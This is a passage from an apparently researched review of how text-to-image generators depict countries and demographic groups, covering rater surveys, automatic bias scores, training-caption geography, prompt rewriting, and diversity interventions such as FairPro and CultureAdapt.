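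But the target then depends on how the groups are divided. With the four groups white, Black, Asian and other, Asians should make up 25% of the images. With FairFace's seven groups, which split Asians into Indian, East Asian and Southeast Asian, they should make up 43%. Equal shares can also be absurd for country prompts, since, as Dehdashtian and colleagues note, half of all generated Iranians would have to wear turbans.

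A third position is that images should show the full range of people who fit the prompt, without fixed shares. In *Imagen 3* (2024), Google's developers say they aim for varied outputs within what the user has asked for. This suits the many users who want a few believable pictures rather than a statistical sample, and it works where no reliable figures exist. Its weakness is that the standard is very easy to meet, since one elderly woman in a thousand images would extend the range even though almost no user would see her.

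A minimum share for each group would make the goal testable. Smith and colleagues similarly recommend stating in advance how large a deviation from any target is acceptable. Such a test needs about 385 images per prompt to measure a share near 50% to within five percentage points, whereas Naik and Nushi used 50.

Some researchers leave the choice of target distribution to others. *FairGen* (2025) describes a method for producing any chosen distribution and treats defining a fair one as outside its scope. Nizam and Davis let the user choose between equal shares, national or global statistics, and a custom mix. A language model looks up the figures, cites its sources and rewrites the prompt to match those proportions. For prompts such as "a happy person", where no statistics exist, the system gives each of six skin types an equal share unless the user chooses otherwise. Users can see the target,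 but most will probably keep the default, which someone still has to choose.

The case for using census data as the benchmark is stronger for country prompts than for occupation prompts. Someone who asks for "a person from Iran" is asking about a particular population, so an equal mix of the world's racial groups would be a poor answer. The objection about past exclusion is also weaker for age and sex, because showing Iranians at their real ages doesn't keep anyone out of a profession. It still applies to "a doctor in Iran", where matching the real share of women could reproduce the effects of barriers to entering the job.

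## What people from the countries say about the images

Several research teams have asked people to judge generated images of their own countries, because no statistical office records what a Mexican wedding or a Finnish kitchen usually looks like, and Mexicans and Finns have seen many of them. The answers show whether people recognise a scene and find it acceptable, but not how common it is. For example, a Nigerian who gives full marks to a picture of a tin-roofed house confirms that such houses are familiar, but they could make up 10% or 70% of Nigerian homes.

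### Ratings from 27 countries

*Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models* (Basu, Babu and Pruthi, 2023) reports one of the first large surveys of this kind, with 540 participants in 27 countries. The researchers used DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion to generate images of ten common things: beaches, cities, dresses, festivals, flags, houses, kitchens, parks, roads and weddings. Each participant rated 80 images, half from default prompts and half from prompts that named the participant's country. The ratings measured how well each image reflected the participant's own surroundings, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("to a great extent"). The researchers discarded the answers of anyone who failed trick questions, such as a picture of mangoes described as apples.

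| Raters' country | Default prompt | Country named |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.35 | 3.54 |
| India | 3.24 | 3.74 |
| Mexico | 2.59 | 3.83 |
| New Zealand | 2.23 | 3.10 |
| Japan | 1.95 | 3.55 |
| Greece | 1.94 | 3.43 |
| Average of all 27 | 2.39 | 3.49 |

When prompts didn't name a country, average ratings were below 3 in 25 of the 27 countries. Americans and Canadians gave DALL·E 2's default images of houses an average of 3.95, while everyone else gave them 2.09. Naming the country raised the average rating by 1.44 points for DALL·E 2 and 0.75 for Stable Diffusion. Americans' ratings rose least, by 0.19, probably because the default images already looked American.

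Part of the gain may come from the word "typical", since the country prompts asked for "a typical house in Japan", for example, while the default prompts asked only for "a house". Realism may also have contributed. Participants found the images from country prompts more realistic on average, and they said that realism had moderately influenced their ratings.

The default ratings correlated with population (0.64) but not with income per head (−0.03). Basu and colleagues suggest that the training data may contain more images from populous countries. But without India and the United States, which have the largest populations in the sample and gave the highest ratings, the correlation with population falls to about 0.4.

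The income result is also limited because the survey covered so few poor countries that it could easily have missed an effect of income. The researchers tried to reach residents of 88 countries, but got only two responses from Nigeria, one from Pakistan and none from Egypt or Ethiopia. South Africa is the only African country in the results.

Differences between countries may also reflect how people use the scale. If Indians tend to give higher marks than Japanese people for equally familiar images, India will score higher for that reason alone. The gain from naming a country in the prompt is more reliable, because the same people rated the images made with and without the country's name.

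### Why a high rating can hide a lack of variety

Suppose 70% of people in a country live in houses and 30% in flats, and everyone gives a picture 5 if it shows their own type of home and 1 if it doesn't. A generator that always draws houses will have an average rating of

$$0.7\times 5+0.3\times 1=3.8$$

An accurate generator would draw houses 70% of the time and flats 30% of the time. A picture would then match the rater's home with a probability of $0.7^2+0.3^2=0.58$, for an average rating of

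$$0.58\times 5+0.42\times 1=3.32$$

Asking people whether each picture looks familiar rewards a generator for drawing the most common type every time. If raters recognised only the kind of home they live in, a generator that drew flats and houses in their real proportions would score lower than one that drew only the more common kind. Real raters are more flexible, since people who live in flats have usually seen houses too, but this doesn't remove the problem. To detect missing variety, researchers have to show people a whole set of images and ask who or what is absent.

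### Costumes, huts and shamrocks

*Back to the Communities* used a smaller, more detailed survey. The researchers first held workshops with 34 people to develop a checklist for scoring cultural sensitivity. Participants, particularly those with expertise in cultural studies, warned against a universal test, so the researchers instead had small groups rate and discuss images of their own countries. In all, the project involved 59 people from 19 countries.

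The rating stage covered Ireland, Kazakhstan, Mexico, Nigeria, Pakistan, South Korea, Switzerland and Uganda. Google's Gemini made three images for each of 13 prompts per country, or 312 in all. Members of the research team and 16 people they recruited rated the images, so each country had only about three raters.

The raters considered nearly 75% of the images stereotypical and about half of those demeaning. Five of the eight groups repeatedly complained about clothing from their culture that was too elaborate or out of date. In Pakistan, for example, many people wear the shalwar kameez every day, but the raters thought Gemini had drawn a theatrical version of it. Researchers who only counted traditional garments would record this image as showing Pakistani dress and miss the problem.

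People also complained about the settings. Ugandans saw grass-thatched huts and rural scenes, even when the prompt named the capital, Kampala. Images of Irish birthday parties included St Patrick's Day items such as leprechaun hats and shamrocks. Mexicans found Day of the Dead decorations in scenes of ordinary life and blamed the Pixar film *Coco*.

People did not always object to stereotypes. The Swiss raters called every image of Switzerland stereotypical but none demeaning, because the images matched an idealised view that the country promotes to tourists. The Ugandan raters found 60% of the images of Uganda demeaning and worried that such pictures would keep tourists away. An image can therefore be stereotypical without being demeaning, and a single "bias" score would not distinguish the two.

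### Three Nigerians, three opinions

The researchers measured agreement within each group with Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement between raters and $D_e$ is the disagreement we would expect if the same answers were shuffled at random. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. These are the averages over seven questions:

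| Country | Average alpha |
|---|---|
| Pakistan | 0.53 |
| Ireland | 0.42 |
| Kazakhstan | 0.36 |
| Switzerland | 0.29 |
| Uganda | 0.28 |
| Mexico | 0.19 |
| South Korea | 0.01 |
| Nigeria | −0.06 |

The Swiss figure is inflated because it includes perfect scores for the questions about stereotypes and demeaning content, on which everyone gave the same answer for every image. The average for the other five questions is only 0.01.

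Alpha can be low even when raters mostly agree. If one rater calls 2 of 39 images demeaning and another calls none demeaning, they agree on 95% of the images, but alpha is about −0.01 because raters who flag so few images would agree about that often by chance. This may explain the alpha of 0.00 for Nigeria on that question, since the group found only 3% of the country's images demeaning.

The three Nigerian raters disagreed about particular pictures. For one image of a Nigerian person, two men gave satisfaction scores of 4 and 5 out of 5 and saw nothing demeaning. The third rater, a woman and the only one of the three still living in Nigeria, gave it 2 and called it demeaning. Three people are too few to show whether gender, residence or personal taste made the difference, and calling their average "the Nigerian view" would be misleading.

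Local knowledge also varies within a country. One image of a Swiss person included Bavarian lederhosen. The only Swiss German in the group noticed the mistake and gave the image the lowest mark for coherence, while the two French speakers missed it and gave 4 and 5. An average of 3.3 would suggest a mediocre picture and obscure this difference in local knowledge.

People in larger panels also disagree with one another. *CulturalFrames* recruited at least 25 people in each of ten countries. They had to have been born and raised there and still live there, although the researchers relaxed the residence requirement for China. Three people rated each image. Their agreement on how well it matched the prompt and their expectations had an alpha of 0.32, and they gave less than full marks for this 44% of the time.

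Some of the disagreement is related to raters' age and gender. In Chile, the average rating on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.77 among people aged 18–24 and 0.45 among those over 45, although there were probably few older raters. Chilean women gave higher ratings than men (0.80 compared with 0.68), while in China men gave higher ratings than women (0.70 compared with 0.60). A panel of young people from one country can therefore produce a different result from a panel that matches the country's population.

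Raters in Basu and colleagues' survey seem to have agreed more. In 19 of the 27 countries, more than half of the raters chose the same answer on average. If 20 people choose randomly among five options, the most popular option gets nearly a third of the votes on average, because one option usually comes out ahead by luck. The 20% that Basu and colleagues use for random answers is therefore too low. Agreement was 81% on flags but 41% on kitchens, which is not far above chance. The difference makes sense, because a country has one national flag and many kinds of kitchen.

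### What Stable Diffusion's users found hurtful

In *I don't see myself represented here at all*, Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan (2024) interviewed 14 Stable Diffusion users about images of people like themselves. Most saw one set of 50 faces for their nationality and another for their nationality and gender. The study also included 133 crowdworkers, but they ranked only images of "a person", so their answers show little about how the generator depicts particular countries.

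The researchers grouped the complaints into four kinds of harm: stereotyping, erasure (leaving a group out), disparagement (suggesting that a group deserves less respect) and dehumanisation (treating its members as less than human).

A Canadian man of Asian descent did not identify with anyone in the images of Canadians. An Egyptian woman said the generator "thinks of Egypt only in Pharaoh terms". The angriest reaction came from a Venezuelan woman. The safety filter had blacked out 8 of the 50 images of Venezuelan women as too sexual, and she objected to the poses and lack of clothing in some of the rest. Her reaction supports the automatic measurements, because Ghosh and Caliskan's earlier study also found heavily sexualised images for the same prompt.

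Some complaints show that the images don't match the population, while others would be justified even if they did. A Bangladeshi woman saw no women in the images she was shown of "a person from Bangladesh", although about half of Bangladeshis are women. She also belongs to an Indigenous community and found nobody who looked like her in 50 images of Bangladeshi women. Indigenous groups make up only about 1% of the country, so even a generator that matched the population would leave them out of about 60% of sets of 50 images ($0.99^{50}\approx 0.61$). Her disappointment is evidence of how the images affect people, but doesn't show that the generator under-represents the group.

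An Indian man from a city thought it reasonable for most of the images to look rural, because most Indians live in the countryside, but he had expected to see one or two people like him. Since about a third of Indians live in urban areas, an accurate set of 50 images would include around 17 of city residents.

Ghosh and colleagues interviewed 14 people, only one or two per country. Eight were women, and all spoke English. The researchers do not claim that anyone spoke for a whole nation. The interviews can show that a harm occurs and why it hurts, but not how many people in Egypt or Venezuela would feel the same.

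### Who counts as a local?

Researchers define insiders in very different ways. *Jury Duty* (2026), a study of American and Chinese images, recruited ten people aged 24–30 through university social media groups. They had to identify with the culture, speak its language and spend at least ten hours a week on the country's social media. These criteria don't require living in the country. Heavy social media use may make raters familiar with the kinds of pictures that generators learn from, so a generated street might look more normal to them than to someone who walks down the real one every day.

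Online recruitment tends to favour people with good internet access, and studies in English exclude many others. Their samples probably include too many city dwellers, who may find rural images of their country especially unfamiliar. People living abroad can also be more sensitive to a stereotype because they hear it from foreigners. In *Back to the Communities*, Irish people abroad reacted more negatively to repeated images of people drinking Guinness than those living in Ireland did.

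*AI's Regimes of Representation* (2023) used focus groups in Bangladesh, India and Pakistan. Bangladeshi and Pakistani participants pointed out that images of South Asians tended to look Indian. According to Ghosh and colleagues, the Indian participants did not mention this.

Deliberately recruiting minorities can bring in more views. Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025) did this for workshops with 37 people in India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka, reported in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*. They argue that people work out what an image means through discussion and experience, so a narrow rating scale misses much of what matters to them. This is a good reason to collect explanations as well as scores. But a deliberately varied group can't show what share of a population holds each view, and confident speakers can sway others in a discussion.

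Filtering can also hide disagreement. *NormViz* (2026) recruited 212 people from 16 countries to judge pairs of images, then kept only the 3,272 of 8,456 candidate pairs on which most raters agreed and which passed several other checks. This is sensible for a test that needs clear answers, but the remaining images will make each culture look more unanimous than it is.

### Locals and outsiders accept different images

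People may also rate an image highly because they know the stereotype rather than the place. Hall, Bell and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* by showing the same images to people in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia. The 60 annotators whose work passed the quality checks saw real photographs from GeoDE and images from two generators, and chose the regions where similar objects and backgrounds could be found.

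Locals were more likely than outsiders to accept real photographs as representative of their region. They also tended to accept generated images with few regional features, such as a car on an ordinary street. Outsiders more often accepted stereotyped images, including rural scenes and basic infrastructure for Africa and Southeast Asia. One annotator said they recognised African backgrounds by undeveloped houses. Some annotators looked up pictures on Google, which could reinforce the same stereotypes.

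This weakens the support that DALLE STREET's images received from its annotators, who all lived in the United States. But not every local judgement is reliable. An "African" annotator in Hall and colleagues' study could be an Egyptian judging a picture of a Nigerian shop. Only one person from each region rated each image, so differences between the ratings of any single picture could be regional or personal.

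In *CulturalFrames*, images that raters flagged as stereotypical had only slightly lower overall scores (a correlation of −0.21). *CuRe* (2025) uses a better questionnaire, with separate questions on whether people know the object, how likely they are to find it in their country and how stereotypical the image is. Raters can therefore mark an image as both familiar and stereotypical.

The share of images that people call stereotypical also depends on how researchers show them. It was 10–16% for each generator in *CulturalFrames*, compared with 75% in *Back to the Communities*. The studies differed in their countries, prompts and procedure. *CulturalFrames* used one image per prompt and generator, which it acknowledges makes repeated patterns hard to see.

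### When automatic scores match people's ratings

Surveys and automatic measures agree on some large contrasts. Both show that default images resemble the United States more than most other countries. When participants in Basu and colleagues' survey gave higher scores to images from country prompts, CLIP did too in at least 96% of cases. This was an easy test because CLIP compared the images with a prompt that named the country.

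CLIP did much worse on finer distinctions. It matched people's preferences about which of two images better represented a country 52.4% of the time, barely better than chance. Across countries, its average scores for country prompts had almost no correlation with people's ratings (0.01). Its scores also didn't differ between the two generators on these prompts, although people rated DALL·E 2 about 0.6 points higher.

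Some of the errors favour stereotyped images. Hall and colleagues used CLIP to score how well images matched a region. They found that generated images of Africa and Southeast Asia, which were often strongly stereotyped, could score 2–5 points higher than real photographs or generated images of Europe. Alsudais's scorers gave higher scores to traditional clothes when the prompt named a country.

Vision-language models agree with people more on specific visible features than on broader judgements. In *GeoDiv*, their ratings of wealth correlated fairly well with those of local people. In *CulturalFrames*, the best automatic score for how well an image matched its prompt had a correlation of 0.31 with people's ratings, compared with 0.38 between one person and another. The gap was small mainly because the human raters often disagreed.

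For *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) asked residents of the Indian states of Kerala and Tamil Nadu, and blind and low-vision people in Britain, to help write criteria for judging images of objects they knew well, such as Kerala's white and gold kasavu sari. A vision-language model then applied the criteria to new images. Working with single states avoids treating India as one culture, and written criteria let others see what is wrong with an image. But they found several limitations in the automatic judging, so people still need to check whether the model applies the criteria as intended.

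## Experiments on where the associations come from and how to change them

Residents can point out that pictures of Kampala show too many thatched huts, but they can't tell whether the huts came from the training photographs, the image model or a language model that rewrote the prompt. A developer needs to know, because retraining the image model won't help much if the language model added huts to the prompt.

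### Which countries the training captions name

*Where Do Images Come From?* examined captions for 20 common subjects, such as houses, roads and wedding dresses, in three large English-language collections, including Re-LAION, a cleaned version of the collection behind Stable Diffusion. The researchers took up to a million captions per subject from each collection. Gemini 2.5 Flash picked out the place names, software matched them against a geographical database, and Gemini then chose the country. 91% of the countries Gemini assigned were correct on 5,000 web captions that the researchers had labelled by hand. A second program discarded images that didn't show the subject.

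The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada accounted for 48.0% of the captions that named a place, compared with 3.8% for all of Africa and 1.8% for South America. A country's share closely followed the size of its economy (correlation 0.82). In Re-LAION, the correlation was only 0.26 with population and 0.34 with the number of internet users, which the OASIS researchers had used as a proxy for a country's presence online.

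In Re-LAION, 55% of captions overall and 83% of kitchen captions name no place. About 170 of every 1,000 kitchen captions therefore name a place, and if Africa's average share applies to kitchens, only six or seven name one in Africa. Some of the imbalance comes from relying on English, as South America's share rose to 26.4% in Re-LAION's Spanish captions.

Even a few hundred photographs of a country could be varied, so a small share of the dataset doesn't by itself make a country's images stereotyped. The researchers found only a moderate correlation (0.54) between how often a country appeared in Re-LAION and how varied its images were. Norway appeared more often than Mexico, but its images were less varied. Its captions were mostly about mountains, scenic views and bridges, while Mexico's covered a wider range of themes, including police and migrants. A generator could learn a narrow idea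 of Norway from these captions, even with plenty of Norwegian pictures to train on.

### A generator with less variety than its training data

The researchers then tested Stable Diffusion 1.3, an early version trained only on LAION's English captions. They compared its 250 images for each pair of subject and country with real LAION images that had short captions, since those captions were closest to the wording of the prompts.

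Like Hall and colleagues, they used precision to measure realism. They used recall, the share of real images that closely resemble at least one generated image, to measure how much of the real variety the generator reproduces. If a country's cars fall into ten equally common kinds and the generator draws only one kind, but convincingly, precision could be 100% while recall would be at most 10%.

Stable Diffusion had moderate to high precision and near-zero recall across countries and continents. The recall figure may overstate the gap. Two images count as close if they are within a certain distance of each other, and for recall that distance depends on how far apart the generated images are. If the 250 generated cars are nearly identical, the distance is tiny, and even a real car of the same kind can fall outside it.

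This test is informative mainly because its real images came from the kind of data the generator had learned from, so gaps in the data can't fully explain the lack of variety. For example, the generator produced the dilapidated Indian cars described earlier even though the dataset contained many other kinds. One likely contributor is guidance, a setting that makes a diffusion model follow the prompt more closely but reduces variety. Generating the same cars at several guidance settings would show how much it contributes.

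The study did not include retraining a generator on a more balanced collection, which would directly test whether the data cause the stereotypes. The results also concern a 2022 model, and the training data of DALL·E 3 and other commercial systems are not public.

### What the rewriting adds

Alsudais had found the word "traditional" in many of DALL·E 3's rewritten prompts but could not separate the effect of the rewriting from that of the image model. Urman and colleagues designed their study to separate the two. They wrote 280 everyday prompts on 14 topics, including housing, politics, work and religion. Each prompt had one English version that named no place and 31 versions for the combinations of language and place, so DALL·E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5 each received $280\times 32=8{,}960$ prompts in 15 languages.

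Some rewritten prompts add obvious national symbols. DALL·E 3's rewrite of a request for an opposition politician in Australia put the Sydney Opera House in the background and a koala in the foreground. A request for a person doing sports in Egypt became one for a runner beside the Nile with pyramids in the background.

The first of the study's two scores, contextual markedness, measures how much the rewritten prompt changes when the user names a place. Software converts each rewritten prompt into a list of numbers, $e$, and calculates

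$$\text{markedness}=1-\cos(e_{\text{no place}},\,e_{\text{place}})$$

The cosine is 1 when the software rates the two texts as having the same meaning. If the rewritten versions of "a living room" and "a living room in Finland" have a cosine of 0.60, the markedness is 0.40. The United States had the lowest average markedness across the prompts in every system (0.21 to 0.31), followed by the United Kingdom (0.24 to 0.35). Finland, with prompts in Finnish, had the highest, reaching 0.47 in DALL·E 3.

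Language could explain part of this, because the prompts with no place were in English, as were those for the United States and the United Kingdom. But Germany, with prompts in German, came next, ahead of Australia and India, whose prompts were in English. A high score isn't necessarily a fault, because a Finnish living room should differ somewhat from an unspecified one. Random variation would also produce a score above zero even if the system rewrote the same prompt twice.

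The second score, cultural flattening, measures whether the system adds the same few ideas to everything. It is the average of two shares:

$$\text{flattening}=\frac{\text{prevalence}+\text{spread}}{2}$$

Prevalence is the share of the added vocabulary that is distinctive of the place, meaning words whose tf-idf scores are in the top quarter for that system. Spread, described earlier, is the share of prompts that gained at least one of the place's top ten terms. Suppose the rewriting for one country adds 1,000 different words, 180 of them distinctive, and at least one of the top ten terms appears in 238 of the 280 prompts. Prevalence is then 0.18, spread is 0.85, and the flattening score is about 0.52.

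These invented figures resemble the real ones for Switzerland and Finland, which had the highest scores. Finland with Swedish prompts reached 0.55 in GPT-Image-1.5, and Switzerland scored above 0.48 in all three of its languages and all three systems. The table lists the terms that were among the ten most distinctive in every system:

| Place and language | Terms shared by all three systems |
|---|---|
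| Finland, Finnish | winter, snow, snowy, pine, Nordic, Scandinavian, forest |
| Switzerland, German | Alps, alpine, chalet, snow, lake, meadow |
| Egypt, Arabic | pyramid, palm, desert, galabeya (a long robe) |
| Mexico, Spanish | papel picado (cut-paper decorations), tacos, colonial |
| United States, English | suburban |

Egypt's list also included "sphinx" and "papyrus" for DALL·E 3 and "pharaonic" for GPT-Image-1.5. The software removed the names of cities and many landmarks before scoring, so mentioning the Eiffel Tower in every prompt for France would not have raised France's score.

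Switzerland's high position depends on how the formula combines the two shares. Urman and colleagues intended to count a place as flattened only if both prevalence and spread were high, but a simple average lets a high share offset a low one. A place with shares of 0.18 and 0.85 scores 0.52, while one with 0.45 and 0.50 scores 0.48. A geometric mean, the square root of the product, would reverse the order, giving 0.39 and 0.47. The Swiss result is better described as a small set of alpine words appearing in nearly every prompt.

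The score also doesn't measure harm, since the Swiss raters in *Back to the Communities* found none of their country's stereotyped images demeaning. It doesn't measure accuracy either, since Finland has snow for part of the year and some snowy scenes are therefore correct. A fair test would compare the share of snowy prompts with the share of the year that people there see snow.

### Does the rewriting change the images?

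Adding kangaroos to a prompt might make no difference if the image model would have drawn them anyway. Urman and colleagues therefore gave the original prompts and GPT-Image-1.5's rewritten versions to two open generators with no rewriting stage, SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2-dev. They kept the generator and its settings the same within each pair, so only the text changed. They used the English prompts for the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India, about 270 per country. A vision-language model then described every image.

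The clearest results are the shares of descriptions that contain a particular word:

| Word in the description | Country | Generator | Original prompt | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jack (as in Union Jack) | United Kingdom | FLUX.2 | 11.7% | 39.8% |
| jack (as in Union Jack) | United Kingdom | SDXL | 1.8% | 17.9% |
| decker (as in double-decker) | United Kingdom | SDXL | 1.1% | 12.8% |
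| desert | Australia | FLUX.2 | 0% | 14.3% |
| suburban | United States | FLUX.2 | 1.8% | 12.9% |
| kurta (a long shirt) | India | FLUX.2 | 7.8% | 16.7% |
| unpaved | India | SDXL | 6.7% | 0% |

In FLUX.2, the rewriting more than tripled the share of British scenes with a Union Jack. Because nothing else changed within each pair, this is good evidence that rewriting can cause stereotyped images.

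The average flattening score, calculated from the descriptions, rose from 0.75 to 0.86 in SDXL and from 0.85 to 0.98 in FLUX.2. Some of the individual scores are above 1, which is impossible for an average of two shares, so the researchers probably added the shares without dividing by two. The percentage increases would still be correct, but the scores can't be compared with the 0.55 for Finland's rewritten prompts.

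The averages also depend heavily on the United Kingdom. The British score rose by 52% in FLUX.2 and 34% in SDXL, while the American score rose by 1% and 7%. Without the United Kingdom, the average increase in FLUX.2 would have been about 0.04 instead of 0.14.

Markedness also rose, but the extra detail in a longer prompt may explain some of the increase. In FLUX.2, the American images showed the largest typical increase in markedness, although their flattening score hardly changed. Rewriting the prompts seems to have made those images differ more from images whose prompts named no place, without filling them with the same few American symbols.

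India was a partial exception. The image models drew bindis, dhotis and curry from the original prompts, and the rewriting added others, including marigolds, rangoli (patterns drawn on the ground) and the Taj Mahal. The flattening score for India was already high and rose by only 2% to 4%. The rewriting also removed the unpaved roads from SDXL's Indian scenes, so it may have reduced the stereotype of rural poverty while strengthening another.

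The researchers extended the test to Switzerland to see whether the effect was limited to English-speaking places. They compared images from three versions of each prompt: a translation into German, French or Italian, an English version ending "in Switzerland", and GPT-Image-1.5's rewriting of the English version. The rewriting again added cultural items, including fondue and lederhosen. A Swiss rater had spotted lederhosen as a mistake in one of Gemini's pictures, and the word was also among the most distinctive terms that Imagen 4's rewriting added to Swiss prompts in French and Italian. Rewriting may therefore be one source of such mistakes, although nobody has traced how the lederhosen got into Gemini's picture.

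The experiment doesn't show what share of a commercial system's stereotypes comes from rewriting. The rewritten prompts it tested came from only one system, with a small language model that the researchers had selected, GPT-5.4 nano. The open image models may also respond differently from OpenAI's own. In the commercial systems, between a third and just under half of the terms distinctive of a place's images were already distinctive in its rewritten prompts, but some of those items might have appeared without the rewriting, as the dhotis did.

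### Hidden instructions

Recording the rewritten prompt doesn't capture everything that happens to the text. Some newer generators use a language model to convert the prompt directly into numbers for the image model, so there may be no rewritten text to record. The system prompt, which is the developer's standing instructions to that language model, can still affect the result.

*Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) compared four generators that use language models with four that use simpler text encoders, on 1,024 prompts about people in various occupations. The generators with language models deviated more from an even mix of gender, age, ethnicity and appearance. The two groups also differ in other ways, such as training data, so this comparison alone can't show that the language model caused the difference.

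The researchers then removed the system prompt. The numerical version of each prompt became less strongly associated with one gender, and when they used the language model to turn the numbers back into words, the text contained fewer gendered terms. The people described in the text matched the people in the images 64% of the time, which may be near chance. If 80% of the texts described men and 80% of the images showed men, with no connection between the two, they would agree on gender $0.8^2+0.2^2=68\%$ of the time.

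Removing the system prompt made the images only slightly more varied. For prompts that gave just an occupation, the average similarity between images fell from 0.895 to 0.882 in Qwen-Image and from 0.871 to 0.836 in SANA 1.5. Park and colleagues got larger reductions, to 0.856 and 0.744, with a method called FairPro, which asks the language model to identify likely stereotypes in each prompt and write a new system prompt that avoids them while keeping whatever the user specified. FairPro needs no retraining and increased computation by 5% for Qwen-Image and 23% for SANA.

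These results are about occupations, not countries. For a country prompt, the language model would need to identify which details are stereotyped, and it might have learned the same associations as the image model.

### Editing the objects in an image

Another approach is to edit the generator's output rather than change the generator. Mukherjee and colleagues built CultureAdapt, which uses the kind of artifact lists they had made for DALLE STREET to change a picture of one country into a picture of another. GPT-4V lists the objects in the picture, and a second model, Grounding DINO, draws a box around each one. Stable Diffusion 2 then redraws the contents of the boxes from a prompt that combines the list of objects with the name of the new country, and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged.

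An edit counted as successful if it made the picture less similar to the name of the old country and more similar to the name of the new one, as measured by CLIPScore. For example, an edited Greek kitchen would pass if its score fell from 26 to 24 for "Greece" and rose from 20 to 23 for "China". CultureAdapt succeeded for 54% of images, compared with 50% for an earlier method called cap-edit. The difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance. Cap-edit kept pictures slightly closer to the originals, with a similarity of 0.97 compared with 0.94 for CultureAdapt. Three people compared 100 pairs of edited images and showed no clear preference for either method.

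The measure of success is a more serious problem, because alignment scores tend to be higher for images with national costume when a prompt names a country. An edit can easily pass by replacing a plain shirt with a kimono. CultureAdapt may therefore exchange one country's stereotypes for another's, and Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that its output may be stereotyped.

The method also introduces visible errors. If a picture contains many similar objects, the boxes can cover most of it, and Stable Diffusion has to redraw nearly the whole scene. A model that traces the outline of each object would reduce this problem, because the edited area would be smaller. Edited objects in realistic pictures sometimes look artificial, and the software can change the number of objects or distort faces.

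### Asking for what is missing

Users can also name the features that a generator leaves out in their prompts. Basu and colleagues tested this in an appendix to *GeoDiv*, using India, which had some of the lowest affluence ratings. They wrote prompts that specified different levels of affluence and generated more images for levels that were rare in the original set. If most of the original images looked poor, for example, most of the new ones would come from prompts for wealthier scenes.

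Annotators from India then rated both sets. These are the diversity scores for affluence, where 1 means that all levels are equally common:

| Generator | Original prompts | Prompts naming affluence levels |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.52 | 0.88 |

The average increase was 0.33, which shows that the generators could already draw a wealthier India but rarely did so by default. This result is useful to anyone who can't retrain a model, because achieving it only requires writing and running more prompts.

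An even spread isn't a realistic target, but the same method could aim for a different mix. If a housing survey found that 10% of homes were in the top category, a researcher could request 10% of the images at that level, then ask residents whether the pictures show homes of that standard.

The method works only for features that someone has thought to measure. Basu and colleagues knew which affluence levels were missing because Gemini had rated every image. A user who asks for one picture of an Indian house won't know what the generator usually leaves out. The method also changes only the named feature, so a prompt for a wealthy Indian home might still produce a stereotype, such as a palace with elephants.

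*T-DIG (2026)* describes a method that lets users name the features that should vary across a set of images. The paper notes that users could request variation in ethnicity or gender either to counter uniform defaults or to produce stereotyped pictures.

### When requests for diversity make images wrong

Developers often add their own instructions for diversity. In Urman and colleagues' data, the request "a family" became a DALL·E 3 prompt for an East Asian mother, a white father, and three children who were Black, South Asian and Middle Eastern. This avoids an all-white default, but few families in any country have such a mix.

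The problem is more obvious when a prompt refers to real people. In February 2024, Google paused Gemini's images of people after it had produced racially diverse Wehrmacht soldiers and female popes. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured how often such errors occur. They assembled 756 test cases, each with a historical event, a role in it, and the racial groups or genders of the people who took that role. GPT-4o produced the demographic labels from Wikipedia passages. Two people checked 130 of them and judged about 93% correct.

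Wan and colleagues asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2 for images of these people, with and without an instruction such as "from diverse racial groups". FairFace assigned each face to one of seven racial groups. An image scored a point for each group that was correctly present or absent. If the real people were all white and the image also showed Black and East Asian people, five of the seven groups would be right, for a score of 71%.

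DALL·E 3 averaged 64.9% without the diversity instruction and between 56% and 57% with either of two versions of it. This means it got about 2.5 of the seven groups wrong without the instruction and about 3 with it, although mistakes by FairFace may account for some of the errors in both sets. The gender results are less reliable because, for one of the instructions, all four published scores are identical for the two generators, which is probably a copying error.

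To restore accuracy, the researchers had a language model read Wikipedia passages about the event and add the facts it found to the prompt, alongside the request for diversity. This raised DALL·E 3's racial accuracy to between 68% and 70%, higher than with no diversity instruction. Telling the language model to think step by step, without looking anything up, recovered most of the lost accuracy but didn't exceed the original level. However, the test favours the lookup method, which searched Wikipedia with the same kind of queries used to produce the correct answers. Using independent historical sources would make the test fairer.

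Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overcorrection*, tested nine generators for both too little and too much diversity. Of their 60 prompts, 20 left gender and race open, as in "farmer", and 40 implied one or the other, as in "pope" or "Maasai person". Most generators rarely drew people who contradicted the prompt, but they showed little variety when the prompt left gender and race open. Adobe's Firefly showed the most variety and most often drew people who contradicted the prompt.

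They then tried three remedies on Stable Diffusion 3.5. Adding genders and races at random increased variety but also produced errors such as female popes. For the other two remedies, they first asked a language model which groups would fit the prompt. Writing its answer into the prompt worked best. Rewriting prompts can therefore reduce bias as well as add it, depending on the language model's instructions.

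This solution is less complete for country prompts. The researchers used only four racial categories (African, East Asian, Indian and Western) and treated "Mongolian person" as having a fixed race. That rule would stop a generator from inserting random ethnicities into a Mongolian village, but it would also hide Mongolia's minorities and would not stop the generator from showing everyone living in tents.

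Developers can also train a generator to vary its output, so that it needs no extra instructions. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation (2026)* gives an example with 16 pictures of bookkeepers from FLUX.1-dev. Before training, 13 were women and 12 of the 16 were white. Afterwards, 7 were women and 7 were white.

This kind of training could also put people into scenes that don't need them, which would distort the people counts discussed earlier. To check this, the researchers trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to vary race, then gave it 80 prompts for things such as landscapes, food and empty rooms. People appeared in 1.6% of the images, down from 2.2% before the training.
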